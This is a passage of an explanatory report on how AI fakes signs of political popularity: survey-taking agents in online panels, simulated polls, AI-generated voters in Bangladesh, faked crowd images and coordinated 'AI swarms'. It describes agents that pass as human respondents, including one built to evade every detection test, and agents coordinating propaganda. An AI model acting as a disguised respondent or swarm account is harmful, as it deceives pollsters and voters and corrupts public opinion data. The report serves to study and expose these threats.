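In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that answering a survey is much easier for a program than lasting in a managed panel. They say Westwood conflates three things: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that operate in a panel without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. A program of the third kind would need a believable account history and would have to avoid the signs of coordination that companies look for across many surveys.

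Suppose a polling panel has 200,000 members and invites them at random. To fill 16 places in a sample of 1,600, a forger would need to control about 1% of the accounts, or 2,000, each with its own identity. A state poll would require far fewer. If 4,000 of the members live in the state, 1% is only 40 accounts, and seven of them answering a poll of 600 could reverse a one-point lead.

Westwood had already conceded that an attacker would need to create accounts and have panels select them, though he doubts that panels are good at keeping attackers out, because they contain many simpler bots. Rothschild and colleagues also object that he withheld his code, preventing others from checking his claims. The objection is only partly right, because Westwood published the code for generating and analysing the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to surveys. *PNAS*, which published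 his study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five writers works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also paid for the largest attempt to count artificial respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, an automated check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 responses from the other supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

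The check, which Prolific developed, had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and a program of Prolific's own, with 25 from each. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and the result applies only to programs like those tested. However, the flagged responses showed little consistency or comprehension, while the chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

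Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result and said that outsiders cannot verify the result because the company has not given them its checker. Prolific does have a stake, since its chief executive cites the study in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), as support for the way the company runs its panels. He also acknowledges that AI agents can complete surveys and will get better at it.

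An independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), gives less reassuring figures. It included twelve possible tests for AI in a survey given to people in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. The final measure used the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed. The table gives the proportion who failed at least one of these five.

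| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of the failures may be people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so these figures are not counts of artificial respondents. The tests detect different things, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and Prolific's. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was by far the worst and Prolific was among the best. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Prolific's failure rate and that of people tested in person. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July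 2026.

The false responses also changed a result. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample as a whole was significantly more approving than the people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

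Zhang and colleagues also invited independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. Their tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the survey. One designer, who knew all the tests and could practise against them, built an agent that the tests never caught, but it was slow and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would run such an agent for the money. But a political forger does not need to profit from survey payments, and sixteen surveys at that price cost about $100, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

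None of these studies found anyone using artificial respondents to push an election poll towards a candidate. The available evidence shows that a program can give suitable answers and that some panels would struggle to stop it.

### Which polls are exposed

Surveys that anyone can open are the easiest to fill with false answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey, shared online in September 2025, that the researchers expected about 60 people to answer. After three weeks they had 32 responses. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. The jump was easy to notice because the survey was small. A newspaper running an open reader poll would not have this warning, because it has no expected number of participants.

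Westwood considers river sampling, which recruits whoever is online with little or no screening, the polling method most at risk. Verasight (2026), a company that runs its own panel, sees the danger in survey marketplaces, polling firms that depend on them, and general task sites such as Mechanical Turk. A marketplace passes respondents from many suppliers to many surveys, so no single company follows a person over time. A forger who got into one marketplace might also reach several polls at once, which would make Westwood's scenario of five infiltrated polls easier to carry out than it sounds.

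Panels that verify their members are harder to enter. Verasight says in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that it requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares members' details with public records and limits how many surveys they take. Such firms have an interest in presenting the danger as a problem for their competitors. Verasight advertises that independent research found almost no evidence of AI agents among its respondents, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, nine of a small sample of 105 Verasight respondents (8.6%) failed a test, a significantly higher share than among people surveyed in person.

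Westwood thinks polls that choose people at random from lists of addresses or telephone numbers are probably immune to organised contamination. A selected person could still ask a chatbot to fill in the survey, but could not use one invitation to submit fifty responses. Kennedy notes, however, that some of these polls have missed badly in recent elections because the pollsters weighted them poorly.

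### The withdrawn survey of British churchgoers

A British survey shows how much damage false respondents can do even when a large, established firm runs the poll. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. The polling firm YouGov had collected the data online. Lamb reported for CNN that it surveyed 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024.

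The charity withdrew the report in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had reanalysed the 2024 data and found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by "a few points". The firm had not properly applied some of its own anti-fraud measures. *No revival in sight*, by the British research institute NatCen, reports that attendance remains below its pre-pandemic level.

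Nobody has shown that AI was involved. YouGov blamed fraudulent respondents and its own failure to screen them out, an explanation that also fits people rushing through surveys for the reward. Pew notes that such people tend to choose positive answers like "yes". If true attendance had stayed at 8% and every fraudulent respondent claimed to go to church monthly, about 570 of them (4.3% of the 13,146 respondents) would have been enough to produce the reported 12%.

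YouGov also said the problem was worse than usual in this survey because it had set quotas for young people by ethnicity, and hard-to-reach groups have fewer genuine respondents to outnumber the false ones. Weighting can have a similar effect in an election poll. If a pollster has too few young voters and counts each one three times, six false young voters count as 18, more than the 16 false answers needed to reverse a one-point lead among 1,599 people.

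The false revival lasted about eleven months. An election would have exposed a false voting poll sooner, but only after people had voted.

### How companies simulate a poll

A simulated poll needs no human respondents. *AI polls are fake polls*, from Silver Bulletin, the newsletter Nate Silver founded, describes the simplest version. Someone gives a language model a description of a person, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, and asks how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this a few thousand times with different descriptions produces a table that looks like survey data.

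Commercial versions are more elaborate. Aaru, an American start-up, gives its simulated people news that their real counterparts would probably read. Electric Twin, a competitor, uses its customers' existing data about an audience to predict how the same people would answer a new question. It averages predictions from different models and prompts.

Simulations can reproduce some overall results, but the errors are often large. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), G. Elliott Morris and Verasight compared simulated answers with a real survey and found that the models were off by 4 to 23 points on approval of Trump and voting intention by party. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people did. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points, and for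 some it was much larger. Experiments by Pew and others have found that simulations stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

Adding simulated respondents does not correct a simulation's bias. In a random sample of real people, the typical sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, from about 1.6 points with 1,000 people to 0.2 points with 50,000. If a simulation also has a built-in bias of 4 points, its typical error is the square root of the bias squared plus the sampling error squared, which is 4.3 points with 1,000 simulated people and 4.0 with 50,000. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains that more respondents are just more draws from the same model and carry no new information about the public. The margin of error printed beside a simulated result is therefore almost no guide to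 how far the result is from real public opinion.

Aaru's record in 2024 is hard to judge. The day before the presidential election, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. But three days before the election, it gave her a 50.5% chance of winning overall, close to the 48.2% in Silver's forecast, which used real polls. One close election is not enough to show which of two such similar forecasts was better.

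### The dispute over whether they are polls

Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne argue that a poll collects new information by asking people questions, while a simulation predicts what they would have said. Pew agrees. Kennedy, of Pew, allows that AI may eventually imitate real answers more accurately, but says that asking real people is the core of polling.

The companies disagree about whether simulations can replace polls. Cameron Fink, a co-founder of Aaru, predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, and the company says its method is more accurate, faster and cheaper than polling. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, describes surveys and simulations as different tools. He told Silver Bulletin that probably no other data would beat asking people how they will vote, but that his system could help to model turnout. Warner also argues that academics'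 failures show only that academics have not built good simulations, and he shared a comparison in which his company's method beat one from a recent paper.

Aaru's best argument is that real polls also involve a lot of modelling. Pollsters decide how to weight answers and who is likely to vote, and these choices can change the result by several points. Silver Bulletin accepts this but replies that weighting adjusts answers people gave, and a simulation has no such answers. Silver Bulletin's policy is consistent with this reply, since it also excludes statistical models' estimates for districts where pollsters interviewed few people.

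Silver observes in a comment on the article that a model can make a reasonable guess about the views of young Black men who voted for Trump, a group pollsters struggle to reach, but will miss a shift in those views unless someone asks these voters. Simulated polls are therefore weakest as a measure of momentum when a candidate gains or loses support in a way that past data would not suggest.

### How a simulated figure becomes a real one

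In March 2026 Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from a maternal health survey that Aaru had conducted for the organisation Heartland Forward, using computer programs as respondents. FiftyPlusOne notes that the release gave results such as 88% and 43.6% but disclosed only at the bottom that the respondents were not people. Axios's story did not mention this at first. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification, according to Big Muddy's *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026).

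Nobody had to lie for this to happen. Aaru vaguely described its method, and Heartland Forward's release included the description. The label disappeared when a reporter turned a table of percentages into a sentence about "people". An election figure could lose its label the same way, and faster, because a headline such as "Smith leads by four" has even less room for one. Someone who wanted to deceive could publish a simulation with a short note about "AI-assisted methods" and let others drop it.

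Mixing simulated and real respondents makes the label even harder to interpret. In March 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute, which later altered answers in its Florida polling, added 114 AI agents to 373 real people in an online poll. Simulated respondents made up 23% of the sample. If their answers misstated the gap between two candidates by 10 points, the published gap would be off by 2.3 points, even if the real interviews were perfect. Silver Bulletin reports that Electric Twin's co-founder did not consider the approach particularly defensible. FiftyPlusOne excludes both fully simulated and mixed polls from its averages.

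Simulations also make it easier to choose a favourable result, because each new poll needs no real interviews. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* cites work by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few set-up decisions can dramatically change how well a simulation matches human answers. If a campaign tried 20 reasonable set-ups and their results varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, the most favourable would on average be about 7.5 points above the mean. The campaign could publish that result and describe its method truthfully. In the laboratory elections of Boukouras and colleagues, which used polls based on real interviews, voters who saw only the most favourable polls were misled even when they knew about the selection.

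FiftyPlusOne worries that simulations built on polls and polls containing simulated answers will feed into each other until real opinion is lost. Fake polls could enter the same loop. If a company gives its simulated voters current news, and that news includes an invented poll showing a candidate surging, the simulated voters may shift toward that candidate. Their answers would then look like independent confirmation of the fake poll.

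## AI-generated crowds and voters

AI-generated voters, usually given a job, speak for a few seconds in clips that look like television street interviews. Unlike a simulated poll, these clips contain no figures to check against a genuine one, but someone who sees enough of them may come to think that a party has support everywhere. A fake picture of a crowd can give the same impression at a glance.

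### Invented voters in Bangladesh

The best-documented examples of AI-generated voters appeared before Bangladesh's parliamentary election of 12 February 2026. An uprising had toppled Sheikh Hasina's Awami League government in 2024. Two former allies, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the conservative Islamic party Jamaat-e-Islami, were now rivals.

In an entirely AI-generated Facebook video from June 2025, an interviewer asks a woman carrying shopping bags who will get her vote. She answers Jamaat. The vermilion in the parting of her hair suggests that she is Hindu. *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns* (Toma, 2025) analysed 70 such clips for Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation. The clips appeared between 18 and 28 June and together drew over 23 million views and a million reactions. None carried an AI label. The number of people who saw them is unknown,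 since one person can account for several views. Probably far more than 70 were in circulation, because Toma counted only those that appeared in her own Facebook feeds.

Most of the clips came from Veo 3, a Google model that turns a written description into a short video with speech. Google had released it a month earlier. A typical clip lasted eight seconds, and some makers joined several into longer episodes. Veo 3 mostly avoided the warped faces and awkward speech that older video models often produced, although Toma still noticed a slightly mechanical rhythm in the voices.

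Supporters of Jamaat seem to have started the trend. Many of the videos bore the watermark of a Facebook page called "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" (Shibir is the party's student wing), whose creators said activists had launched the campaign on their own. The party's head of publicity said the clips were not part of an organised campaign, though he said Jamaat planned to use AI officially. No official party page is known to have endorsed the videos, but accounts tied to senior figures shared them, including that of Ishaq Khondoker, who expected to stand for parliament. Pages that claimed to be news outlets reposted the clips with their own logos. Jamaat could therefore benefit from the videos without being held responsible for them.

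The characters included rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers, day labourers, professionals, first-time voters, women in hijabs and Hindu women, all of whom said they supported Jamaat. A man in the style of coat that Awami League politicians wear also backed the party, saying he had seen enough of the others. Toma concludes that the makers wanted to present Jamaat as a party that every section of society accepts.

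Unlikely supporters are especially useful for faking momentum, because their support is stronger evidence that a party is winning. Suppose that 50% of devout Muslim men would back Jamaat if it were on course to win, and 40% if it were not. A randomly chosen man from this group is then only 1.25 times as likely to back the party if it is winning, so a viewer who thought its chances were even should raise them to about 56% after seeing one such supporter. If the figures for Hindu women were 10% and 2%, a randomly chosen woman would be five times as likely to back the party if it were winning, and seeing one supporter should raise the viewer's estimate to about 83%. These percentages are invented, and the reasoning holds only if the viewer believes that a reporter stopped a real person at random.

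Supporters of other parties copied the method within days. BNP supporters posted synthetic voters who called Jamaat "merchants of religion". A user named Mamun Abdullah made clips for the National Citizen Party, a new student-led party, one of which had 1.9 million views. Supporters of the Awami League, whose activities the interim government had suspended, used synthetic voters to call for a boycott. Supporters of another religious party, Islami Andolon Bangladesh, used a synthetic voter to invite people to a real rally on 28 June. People also downloaded and reposted clips that attacked a shared opponent, which made it hard to trace who had produced them. Viewers who see equal numbers of synthetic voters from each party learn nothing about who is ahead, but they may still be misled if their feed favours one party.

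By January 2026, some pages were posting such clips routinely. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam counted more than 800 AI-generated videos posted in the first fifteen days of the month by 21 Facebook pages and profiles and their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. Some were the same video posted on several platforms. The administrator of three of the pages wanted an Islamic party in power and denied having a direct financial motive, but acknowledged that the pages earned money.

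Some of these videos made direct claims about momentum. In one, a synthetic police officer said that Jamaat was immensely popular and that foreign powers wanted it in office. In a fake "survey", a supposed journalist asked seven people how they would vote, and five chose Jamaat and two chose the BNP. Even a genuine survey of seven people would have been almost worthless. If the two parties were level, a random sample of seven of their voters would include five or more for Jamaat about 23% of the time.

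*They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026), which draws on another Dismislab investigation, describes a page with a broadcaster's name, Uttorbongo Television, that began in 2021 as "Human Help" and was renamed three times. It started posting synthetic voters in December 2025 and had more than 90,000 followers when Dismislab reported on it the following month. A clip in which a supposed Hindu voter promised that "we Hindus" would vote for Jamaat's symbol, the scales, had more than 1.6 million views. In another clip, a woman presented as disabled accused BNP leaders of taking money from her. The news site The Dissent found that the clip's makers had apparently used the image of a real garment worker injured in the 2013 Rana Plaza disaster.

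The clips with the largest audiences were attacks on the BNP. The most-viewed video on Uttorbongo Television, with more than 8 million views, showed a fruit seller criticising the party. In June, a clip with 3.5 million views had shown a woman saying that people wanted to see the BNP fall "even before it comes to power", which assumes that it would win. Attacks like these are meant to change people's preferences, so the view counts overstate how many people saw a false show of strength.

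Some viewers thought the people were real. Under one pro-BNP clip, a commenter thanked the elderly speaker as "uncle" and urged everyone to vote for the party. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics expert whom Toma consulted, thinks such videos are more dangerous than malicious deepfakes because "we're often less on guard". This is plausible, since people know that politicians are targets for fakery but have little reason to suspect a fruit seller. The comments do not show how many people believed the clips, and Dismislab did not measure whether viewers changed their minds about who would win.

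### Enlarged and invented crowds

After the Awami League lost power, its public marches were small. On the morning of 15 April 2025, fewer than a hundred people marched through the Rampura district of Dhaka behind a banner promising Hasina's return. Two days later, a video circulating on Facebook appeared to show thousands of people at the march. In *AI Used to Inflate Crowds in Awami League Rally Video*, Munmun compared the video with news footage. The banner, the tall buildings and a half-built footbridge matched, but in the video the gaps between marchers were gone and the street was full to the back. Two men had become women, the names on the buses had become unreadable, and the soundtrack had new slogans.

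One version of the video had more than 300,000 views and another almost 400,000, and a profile in the name of a former Awami League member of parliament shared a longer cut. The aim was clearly to show strength. Fact-checkers had caught other supposed Awami League rallies because the streets in them did not exist or the banners were gibberish. A video that starts from real footage is harder to dismiss this way, because someone who looks up the march will find that it took place, with the same banner in the same street.

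Reposting may also make such a video more believable. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?* that people judged images they had already seen to be more credible than new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated.

Before the Makerfield by-election in Britain on 18 June 2026, a fake image spread on X, Bluesky and Facebook that seemed to show thousands of people in Wigan protesting against Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party. The caption on X read "Makerfield says NO to Nigel Farage". According to Full Fact's *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election*, the large square in the picture does not exist, and the shopping centre beside it had already been demolished. Some banners were for Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and for a group that re-enacts the English Civil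 War, so the image may have begun as a joke. Real protests and leafleting events against Reform in Wigan had reportedly drawn about 60 people.

The people who shared the image with that caption presented it as a sign that Reform was unpopular locally, whatever its maker intended. The image did not show which rival was best placed to beat Reform, so it was less useful for strategic voting than an invented poll would have been. A by-election is a good target for such a fake because there are usually few polls to contradict it, but it also takes place in a small area where many voters know what the town centre looks like.

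In India, an AI-generated picture of a crowd embarrassed the opposition parties it was supposed to help. On 1 November 2026, the INDIA bloc, an alliance of opposition parties, held a rally at the Ramlila Maidan, a large open ground in Delhi, to protest against alleged irregularities in the electoral rolls. *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked to INDIA's ‘Chalo Dilli’ Rally* (Anika K, 2026) examined the picture, which supposedly showed the ground packed at 9:30 that morning. The stage did not match a Reuters photograph of the real one, and the faces on the banners did not look like the party leaders they were meant to show. Another image imitated a newspaper report about a surge in railway passengers before the rally. It was dated Monday 27 October, but 27 October was a Tuesday. The fake report had the same aim as a crowd picture but needed only a headline and a small photograph of a station.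 A few days later, Anika K found another AI-generated picture of the crowd.

The day after the rally, Kiren Rijiju, a government minister, mocked Congress, the main party in the alliance, for failing to fake a photograph properly. Cobrapost's *Can't Even Fake It Right* (2026) reports that the image he attached came from posts by a Congress member of parliament, Vamsi Gaddam, and other party leaders. Its creator is unknown. Congress responded with drone footage, but by then the argument was partly about the fake image.

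That did the party more harm than good, because a real crowd had been there. Mithun MK (2026) reports in *Rijiju says Congress used AI image to inflate Ramlila crowd* that the alliance had forecast about a million people. Sambit Patra, a governing-party politician, objected that 5,000 to 7,000 of the 28,000 chairs were empty in mid-afternoon, along with 40% of the ground. Even by his count, at least 21,000 chairs were taken.

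The fake photograph of Philadelphia's "No Kings" march in March 2026 was also unnecessary. Broad Street Review's *A fake photo of Philly's No Kings 3 march went viral* points out that early counts put attendance at that day's protests across the United States at 8 million or more. The image exaggerated the strength of a movement rather than a candidate. Munmun describes similar videos from 2025 that showed "thousands" of people at anti-immigration rallies in Australia and student protests in Indonesia.

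Some fake crowds have purposes other than showing strength. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025) describes a TikTok video that Maximilian Krah, a politician in the far-right party AfD, posted in March 2024. It used an AI-generated image of an endless crowd of migrants to frighten people. The AI-generated French farmers' protests that appeared around December 2025 were made to attract clicks, according to Euronews' *How AI-generated content is imitating farmer protests to drive up clicks*. Makers of such clips do not care who is winning, but their videos could still affect how large viewers think a movement is.

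### What a larger crowd changes

Scholz and Weidmann (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving?*, tested whether altered pictures change people's estimates of how many protesters turned out. They used 814 authentic photographs from eight protest movements in Chile and Lebanon. One AI model marked the people in each photograph, and a diffusion image generator then added or removed people. Participants saw a series of images, some authentic and some altered, and rated the size of the crowd. Those who saw enlarged crowds gave higher estimates than those who saw the original photographs, and those who saw reduced crowds gave lower ones.

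AI fakes can therefore make a crowd seem smaller as well as larger, and a campaign could use them to make an opponent's rally look empty. The effect is probably weaker on social media than in the experiment, where participants had to concentrate on the size of each crowd and had no news reports to compare it with. Scholz and Weidmann asked about crowd size, not about popularity or the chance of winning.

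Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, ran two experiments in Germany with politically interested people around a national election. Learning how many people had taken part in major climate demonstrations made participants think the movement was more effective, and may also have made them more confident in their own ability to take part in politics. Their environmental attitudes and vote intentions did not change.

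Together, the two results suggest that a fake crowd makes a movement look strong but wins no votes. That is probably right as a rough guide, although neither study followed one group of people from seeing a fake image to voting. True information about very large protests did not change the German participants' vote intentions, so a doubtful picture of a smaller crowd should be even less likely to change the vote intentions of people like them.

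The results might differ for other voters and other crowds. Politically interested people already know a good deal about the race, while Lammers and colleagues found the strongest bandwagon effect among people who know little about politics. A climate march is also not direct evidence of which party will win, so someone may be convinced that the movement is powerful and still expect the Greens to come fourth. A party rally is more closely linked to the election result, and Fisher and colleagues found that visible local campaigning did raise a party's perceived chances. The German experiments could also have missed a shift of a fraction of a point.

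An experiment could close the gap by showing some voters an authentic photograph of a candidate's rally and others a version with an enlarged crowd, then asking both groups how big the crowd was, who they thought would win and how they intended to vote. If the groups differed in their estimates of crowd size but not in who they expected to win, the fake would have failed to create the expectations meant to influence votes.

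A fake crowd may affect a party's existing supporters more than other people. In the German experiments, the movement's perceived effectiveness rose more among more involved participants. One commenter on the Awami League video wrote that Hasina would return to Bangladesh and nobody could stop it. For a party that has lost power, keeping such people willing to march may matter more than persuading anyone else, and enough encouragement could eventually make its real marches larger. But the thousands of people that AI added to the Rampura march cannot go home and talk to family and neighbours, as real marchers do.

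### Real crowds dismissed as AI-generated

Politicians argued about crowd sizes long before image generators existed. Donald Trump began his first term in 2017 by exaggerating the attendance at his inauguration. AI has made it easier to claim that a rival's crowd was never there.

On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, spoke at an aircraft hangar near Detroit. Media reports put the crowd at 15,000, although at least one took the number from her campaign. Donald Trump then posted that "there was nobody at the plane" and that Harris had used AI to create the crowd. His supporters pointed out that the side of her aircraft did not reflect the crowd. FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit, But Detractors Spread Bogus Claim* (2024) cites photographs and videos from several news organisations as evidence against him. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist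 at Berkeley, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and found that even a large crowd would have appeared as only a thin sliver in the reflection. Two computer models also found no signs of AI generation in the photograph of the crowd, which a Harris campaign worker had taken.

After Trump's rally in Hebron, Kentucky, on 11 March 2026, a user of the social network Threads made a similar claim about his own crowd, writing that it "disappears like magic" on the phone screens of people filming him. Television pictures showed rows of supporters behind him, while the phones seemed to show a blank white space. Payne (2026), in *Crowd Behind Trump At Kentucky Rally Was NOT AI-Generated*, explains that people on the floor were pointing their phones up at the stage, so they filmed the white wall above the supporters. A side view of the hall shows both the wall and the people, which is better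 evidence than the AI detectors Payne also used, one of which could only rule out Google's own tools.

In both cases, people who disliked a candidate used a real but misunderstood visual detail as proof of fakery. The main difference was that one accuser was a Threads user and the other was a presidential candidate, who could put the accusation in front of millions of supporters and make news with it. Such accusations do not need to involve AI. In January 2024, after an estimated 1.4 million Germans demonstrated against far-right extremism, far-right politicians claimed that pictures of the crowds were manipulated, according to DW's *Far right claim media inflating size of protests* (2024).

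This is the liar's dividend, and a little arithmetic shows how it depends on the number of fakes in circulation. Suppose that a viewer thinks a candidate is as likely as not to have drawn a large crowd, and that every candidate who draws one publishes a photograph of it. Let *f* be the chance that a candidate who failed to draw a crowd publishes a convincing fake. After seeing a photograph of a full hall, the viewer should put the probability that the crowd was real at

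1 / (1 + *f*)

Suppose half of candidates draw large crowds, and all of those publish photographs of them. If none of the other candidates fake a crowd, every crowd photograph is real. If one in five of them does, 83% are real, and if they all do, only 50% are, so a photograph is worthless as evidence of a candidate's support. Each additional fake therefore weakens all crowd photographs as evidence, including the forgers' own and those of honest candidates. Falsely calling a crowd AI-generated has the same effect, by persuading viewers that fakes are more common than they are.

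The Delhi rally shows why a fake made on a party's own behalf is so useful to its opponents. Journalists could refute Trump's false accusation against Harris within days, but Rijiju's main point, that the photograph was fake, was true. Allies of his government were also saying that the ground was largely empty, and a reader who saw the fake exposed could easily have concluded that the drone footage was fake too.

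A large crowd is still relatively easy to prove real, because thousands of people were there and many took pictures. Only the voter and the reporter can vouch for a genuine street interview. If a party dismissed a real Hindu supporter of Jamaat as another AI character, somebody would have to find her and persuade her to appear in public again.

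## Automated accounts that imitate a majority

Social media accounts can make a candidate look popular without a poll or a picture, because platforms display totals of what accounts do, and coordinated accounts can raise most of these totals. Their posts fill the search results for a candidate's name, and their replies under a news story make it look as if most readers agree with them. Their likes and shares raise the counts that users see, and also lead the platform's ranking software, which favors posts with early engagement, to show a post to more people.

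Trending lists usually feature topics that rise suddenly, so small topics are easy to push onto them. If a mayoral candidate's name normally appears in 200 posts an hour, 500 accounts that each name the candidate in four posts within an hour bring the total to 2,200, eleven times the usual level.

Graphika, a company that investigates online influence networks, found a crude example before Colombia's parliamentary elections in March 2026. A network of 176 accounts on X posted links to other platforms roughly every minute, day and night. It promoted videos for and against President Gustavo Petro, and some that had nothing to do with Colombia. The network inflated the apparent reach of partisan content on both sides, so it is hard to see who could have gained. Code fragments in the posts suggested ordinary automation, and Graphika only suspects that AI helped write the script.

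### What language models change

A page of supportive comments is persuasive because the commenters seem to be independent. Suppose each comment is 1.2 times as likely to appear if a candidate is popular as if the candidate is not. A reader who starts with even odds and sees comments from 20 independent people should be about 97% sure that the candidate is popular. If one operator wrote all 20, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, and the reader should be only about 55% sure.

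A language model can hide the fact that one operator is behind many accounts by varying the wording of their posts. *Generative Propaganda* calls this "AIPasta", after copying and pasting. It cites an experiment in which people were significantly more likely to mistake messages for a real consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the messages were copied. An Indian influencer told the study's researchers that variety helps to get a hashtag trending, because fact-checkers notice repetitive captions and point out that someone has paid for them. Operators in India still hired people to post, since labour there is cheap, and used AI only for the wording.

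In Taiwan, fact-checkers and officials were more worried that fake posts would crowd out real discussion. After a mistranslated government alert described a satellite flyover as a missile, there were bursts of posts with AI-generated variations in wording. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic. AI also helps foreign operators avoid the mistakes that used to expose them when they converted simplified Chinese characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. But fluency can also raise suspicion. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, distrusted accounts that argued well on a Taiwanese forum and in English at the same time, because real users could not have translated so quickly. The interviews are good evidence that operators use these methods, but they do not measure how many people the posts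 persuaded.

Language models can also sustain a persona. Older automated accounts repeated a script and could not answer real users who challenged them. An account run by a model with stored memory can keep the same job, home town and opinions for months, and reply in character. One interviewee learned that a believable history matters after she hired an operation to comment on her behalf and its accounts turned out to have posted earlier for the party she opposed.

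### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that these abilities could combine to make something much more effective than a network of scripted accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards a shared goal while varying what they post. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

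Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm can manufacture consensus across communities that rarely talk to each other. Its accounts join several of these communities, post the same message in each one's own style, and like one another's posts. Members then see what looks like agreement among unconnected people, even across political divides. Schroeder and colleagues think citizens update their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence, so some will adopt the view and pass it on. Because real people are then spreading the message, it would remain even if the fake accounts were removed.

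Some of the argument is documented. Language models have shifted people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes and fabricated news outlets have appeared in recent election campaigns. The rest is prediction, including the illusion of majority agreement, thousands of automated experiments to find the most effective wording, and the resulting loss of trust in elections. Schroeder and colleagues call these predictions "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

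Later research has added more evidence of what AI agents can do than of their use in real campaigns. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes agents that coordinated without human direction in a study rather than a real campaign. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election, but people using AI tools could have produced these. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, write that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume and translation.

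### How a false majority changes group decisions

People who see only part of a group can get a distorted view of it, even if nobody posts anything false. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested this effect in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), with 2,520 people recruited online. Each game lasted four minutes and had 24 players in two parties of 12. Players could keep changing their voting intention while watching a small poll of other players, which they knew was only a sample. If a party finished with more than 60% of the vote, its members received a payoff of 2 and the other party's members received 0.5. If neither did, nobody received anything, so supporters of a side that seemed to be losing had a reason to switch.

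The researchers varied only who saw whom. Suppose each of the 24 players sees six others and is seen by six others. Each party's 12 members then fill 72 of the 144 places in the polls. If 18 players each see four yellows and two purples, they use up all of yellow's places, and the other six players, all purple, see only purples. Three-quarters of the group now sees a poll in which yellow is winning, although the parties are the same size and every player is equally visible. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to waste an opponent's votes.

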